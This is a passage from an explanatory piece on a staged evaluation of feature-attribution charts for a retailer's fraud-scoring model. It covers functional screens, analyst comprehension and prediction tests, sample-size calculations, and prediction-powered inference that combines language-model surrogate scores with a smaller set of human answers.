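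The program repeats the test with replacement values copied from similar approved orders, because the first set of values might create orders that no customer could place. A chart must pass both versions. The retailer registers both sets of values beforehand so that nobody can later pick the one that gives better results. It also trains a second forest on shuffled labels and rejects any method whose charts barely change.

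Charts A, B and C pass the harder version of the test, scoring 86%, 81% and 78%. Chart D fails with 49%, though it still beats the 8% that resetting random features would have scored. The retailer drops D but could show it in a small share of later reviews, to check that the test hasn't screened out a useful chart.

### Checking that analysts read the charts as intended

Sixty analysts each see one of the three remaining charts and answer six questions about what it means. One question is whether the order would have been approved if only the addresses had matched. The right answer is that the chart doesn't show this, because the caption covers the red features together. Questions like this matter because people tend to miss what an explanation leaves out.

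Eighteen of the 20 analysts pass with chart A and 17 with chart B, but only 9 pass with chart C. Method C often picks features whose labels analysts misread, such as the ratio of a card's weekly to monthly spending. The retailer could rewrite the labels and test them on new analysts, but in this example it drops C. With 20 people per chart, this check can only catch serious problems. If 16 of 20 pass, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

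*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* excluded people who failed a comprehension check twice before they were assigned to a condition, which kept the groups comparable. The retailer counts failed checks as evidence against the chart and doesn't exclude people from later stages for misreading it, because excluding them would make the chart look better than it is.

### How many analysts the prediction test needs

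In the next stage, analysts predict the model's output, and the retailer wants to detect a gain of 10 percentage points in correct predictions. It expects analysts' individual scores to have a standard deviation of 20 points. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a two-sided 5% test, the calculation is:

People per group = 2 × SD² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference²

= 2 × 400 × 7.85 / 100 = 62.8, or 63 people

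The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The number of people needed per group depends heavily on the standard deviation, which ranged from 12.5 to 23.7 points across conditions in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. At 23.7, the retailer would need 89 people per group.

The retailer can reduce the number of analysts it needs by measuring each one more than once, which it can do in two ways. The first is to have each analyst predict more orders, which makes individual scores less noisy. If analysts predict 20 orders and get about half right, chance accounts for about 125 of the 400 in variance (SD²). Doubling the orders to 40 would cut the requirement from 63 analysts per group to 53. Adding still more orders could not cut it below 44, because the rest of the variance comes from real differences between analysts.

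The other way is to test each analyst both with and without the chart, so that those differences largely cancel out. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a formula for such paired designs. Without any help from a cheap score, which comes in later, it amounts to:

People in total = 2 × SD² × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference²

Here r is the correlation between a person's two scores. If r is 0.5, the retailer needs 32 people in total instead of 126. But an analyst who has learned from a chart how the model behaves can't unlearn it before the no-chart test, so the retailer uses separate groups for this stage.

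### Testing whether analysts can predict the model

In an earlier session, 189 analysts gave their opinions on a large set of orders without seeing the model's scores. The retailer assigns these analysts at random to chart A, chart B or no chart. Each analyst studies 20 practice orders with the model's scores, then predicts whether the model scored each of 40 new orders above or below 560. Nobody sees a chart during the test, so the charts can't leak the model's scores for the new orders.

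For each analyst, the retailer picks 20 test orders where the analyst had disagreed with the model and 20 where they had agreed. The disputed orders provide the main result, because an analyst can't get those right by repeating their own opinion.

Practice scores would be a poor substitute for test scores. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, people solved puzzles in a practice section and then a test section. Their scores held steady if they had actionable explanations but dropped sharply if they had placebic ones.

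| Orders | No chart | Chart A | Chart B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 42% | 55% | 43% |
| Agreed | 90% | 88% | 90% |

To interpret these results, the retailer adapts a rule with four outcomes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* If the 95% interval for the gain lies above zero and includes 10 points or more, the chart passes. If the interval lies between zero and 10, the gain is real but too small. If it includes zero but not 10, there is no useful gain. If it includes both, the result is inconclusive.

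Chart A's gain on disputed orders is 13 points, with an interval from 6 to 20, so it passes. Chart B's gain is 1 point, with an interval from −6 to 8, so the retailer drops it. Testing two charts makes it more likely that one passes by luck, but the retailer would still test that chart on the real task. If this were the last stage, the retailer should use a stricter significance level for each chart and about 77 people per group.

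### Testing the chart on real decisions

Fifty of the remaining 51 analysts now review past orders whose outcomes the retailer knows. The set contains fraud at the true rate. Analysts can approve, decline or escalate each order, as they would at work. As in the main fraud experiment, an escalated order counts as a correct decision but adds ten minutes to the time.

Each analyst works with the score alone, with the score and chart A, and with the score and a placebo chart of six random features. The retailer varies the order of these conditions between analysts so that practice doesn't favour the placebo, as it may have in the main fraud experiment. Analysts may still use what they learned from chart A in later conditions, which would shrink the differences between conditions, so the retailer also runs the comparison using only each analyst's first condition.

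This stage needs many reviews because regret is zero for most decisions and large for a few. With the error rates in the earlier example and orders of equal value, the standard deviation of regret is about 24 points per review. Detecting a 2-point fall then takes about 2,300 reviews per condition, or 46 per analyst. Orders of unequal value would require more reviews. At about a minute per review, each analyst needs over two hours to complete the three conditions.

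By the same rough calculation, the main fraud experiment, with 500 reviews per condition, could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more. It found no benefit from explanations, but it could have missed a benefit that this retailer would consider worthwhile.

| What the analyst saw | Percent dollar regret | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 9.2 | 52 |
| Score and chart A | 8.9 | 61 |
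| Score and placebo chart | 9.3 | 58 |

Chart A lowers regret by 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from a 1.7-point fall to a 1.1-point rise. The interval excludes the 2-point fall the retailer wanted, so the retailer does not deploy the chart. If regret had fallen enough, the retailer would also have checked whether analysts had become better at judging the score or just more willing to agree with it.

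The chart did teach analysts how the model behaves, so it might still help the people who audit the model. They would use it for a different purpose, so the retailer would need to test it again with them and measure a different main outcome.

### Combining a cheap score with a few human answers

Suppose the auditors want to know how often people would read chart A correctly across 10,000 past orders. A language model acting as a surrogate participant answers a question about every chart and gets 72% right. Staff answer the same question for 200 orders picked at random and get 63% right. On those 200, the language model gets 74% right.

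The language model does 11 points better than people where the retailer can compare them, so the retailer subtracts 11 points from its overall result:

.72 − (.74 − .63) = .61

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The language model can be badly wrong without biasing the estimate, as long as the 200 orders are a random sample and nobody used the staff's answers to train it. A poor score just makes the estimate less precise, so it is better to weight the score by how informative it is:

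Estimate = human average − w × (score's average on the shared cases − its average on all cases)

With w at 1, this gives .63 − .02, or .61 again. With w at 0, the language model has no effect and the result is .63. The best weight depends on how strongly the score correlates with people's answers. In this example, it would be about 0.2 for a correlation of .2 and about 0.9 for a correlation of .8.

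Chen and colleagues show that with the best weight and a very large number of cheap scores, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation, and that no other use of the same scores can do better on large samples.

| Correlation with human answers | Largest fall in variance | Human answers needed to match 200 without the score |
|---|---|---|
| .2 | 4% | 192 |
| .5 | 25% | 150 |
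| .8 | 64% | 72 |

Most functional metrics have correlated so weakly with human results that using them would barely reduce the amount of human data needed. Language models may not do much better. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones. The result was as precise as 11,275 human decisions would have been, which implies a correlation of about .35. In two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

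Noise in people's answers also limits the savings. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied the same kind of correction to 10,000 crowd judgements of computer-written summaries and answers. For most questions, judges disagreed about the same text about as much as the texts really differed from each other. Even a score that perfectly predicted the average judgement would then only halve the number of human answers needed. The actual saving was 7% to 13%.

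Asking a better question can help as much as finding a better score. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to correct a summary instead of rating it, the noise fell to about a third of its previous level. For a fraud chart, asking people a question with a definite answer would probably produce less noise than asking them to rate the chart's clarity.

The retailer has to estimate the weight from its human answers. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that when there are few answers, estimating the weight can lose more precision than a weakly correlated score adds. In the experiments of *PPI++* (2023), however, the weighted estimate was essentially never worse than human answers alone. If the correlation in a pilot is close to zero, the retailer should use only the human answers.

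The usual formulas also assume that the answers are independent, which they aren't if each person answers many questions. Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested the method on television news, where images from the same source tend to be alike. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less than 60% of the time. Their correction can restore the intended 95% and works even when people have judged only some of the cases in a group.

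Spreading the work across more people also helps. If answers from the same person have a correlation of .05, 200 answers are worth about 58 independent answers when 4 people give 50 each, and about 174 when 50 people give 4 each.

When the retailer compares two charts, the score has to predict the difference in how well people do with each. A language model might predict very well which orders people find confusing, but not whether chart A makes those orders less confusing. Its scores would then help estimate how well people do overall but be nearly useless for choosing a chart.

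### Learning a score from human answers

The retailer could build a score from its analysts' answers instead of using an existing one. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs fewer than 100 human ratings. A language model writes possible criteria for a task and scores examples on them. The method adds the most relevant of 48 existing metrics, then uses regression to find the combination that best predicts the human ratings.

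They tested it on tasks such as simplifying sentences and writing product descriptions. With the better of two language models, its rank correlations with human ratings ranged from .15 to .38, higher than those from simply asking the language model to rate the output. With the other model, the correlation for travel plans was about zero. For simplified sentences it was .32, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about .48 if the ratings follow a bell curve. By the formula above, a score with that correlation would reduce the number of human answers needed by at most 23%.

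For a fraud chart, the inputs to the score could include deletion scores, the number of bars and a language model's rating of the labels. The retailer would need one set of human answers to build the score and another to correct it. Using the same answers for both would make the score look more accurate than it is and the correction too small.

### Which parts researchers have tried on explanations

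Researchers have already used most of the stages to test explanations. Jesus and colleagues set their hypotheses, smallest effect of interest and statistical tests in advance, and used early-stage results to choose the sample size for the explanation stage. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* combined a comprehension check with forward simulation and a registered analysis plan. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested real decisions with placebo charts. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues combined functional metrics with human decisions, but had no screening step between the two. None of these studies took one set of explanations through all four stages, so the complete sequence is untested.

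The sample-size formula is standard statistics, and survey researchers have long used a version of the correction for cheap scores. The examples of prediction-powered inference above come from outside explainable AI, and Ryan and colleagues did not test their method on explanations of a model's output. Kenny and colleagues provide evidence that language models can rank explanations, but did not correct the models' scores with human answers. The retailer should therefore treat the correction as a possible saving and plan a study that would be large enough without it.

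### What to do when the results conflict

The retailer should decide how to handle conflicting results before it sees any. Some of the combinations below can occur only if the retailer lets a few rejected charts through to later stages.

| Functional screen | Predicting the model | Real task | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Gain | Better than the score alone and the placebo | Deploy the chart as an explanation |
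| Pass | Gain | Better than the score alone, but no better than the placebo | Don't credit the chart, and try a simple prompt to slow down |
| Pass | Gain | No useful gain | Keep it off analysts' screens, and consider testing it with auditors |
| Pass | Gain | Worse than the score alone | Reject it for analysts, and check whether they accept more of the model's mistakes |
| Pass | No gain | Better than the score alone and the placebo | Deploy it as a decision aid, without claiming that it helps analysts understand the model |
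| Pass | No gain | No useful gain | Redesign or drop it |
| Fail | Gain or no gain | Better than the score alone and the placebo | Don't present it as an explanation, and find out why it helps |
| Fail | Gain or no gain | No useful gain | Drop it |
| Pass or fail | Gain or no gain | Inconclusive | Collect more reviews or keep the current screen |

The retailer will be tempted to deploy a chart that improves decisions even if it fails the functional screen. To see how fragile the benefit is, the retailer can test the chart on past orders in which the usual patterns don't hold. In the earlier example, analysts would review orders that have the device or the odd addresses but not both. If the chart still helps on those orders, the retailer could offer it as a list of things to check, with a caption that doesn't mention the model.

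A chart that passes every stage can also become incorrect when the retailer retrains the model. Repeating the functional screen after each retraining takes little work. The retailer would need to repeat the real task only if the charts or the accuracy of the scores changed noticeably.
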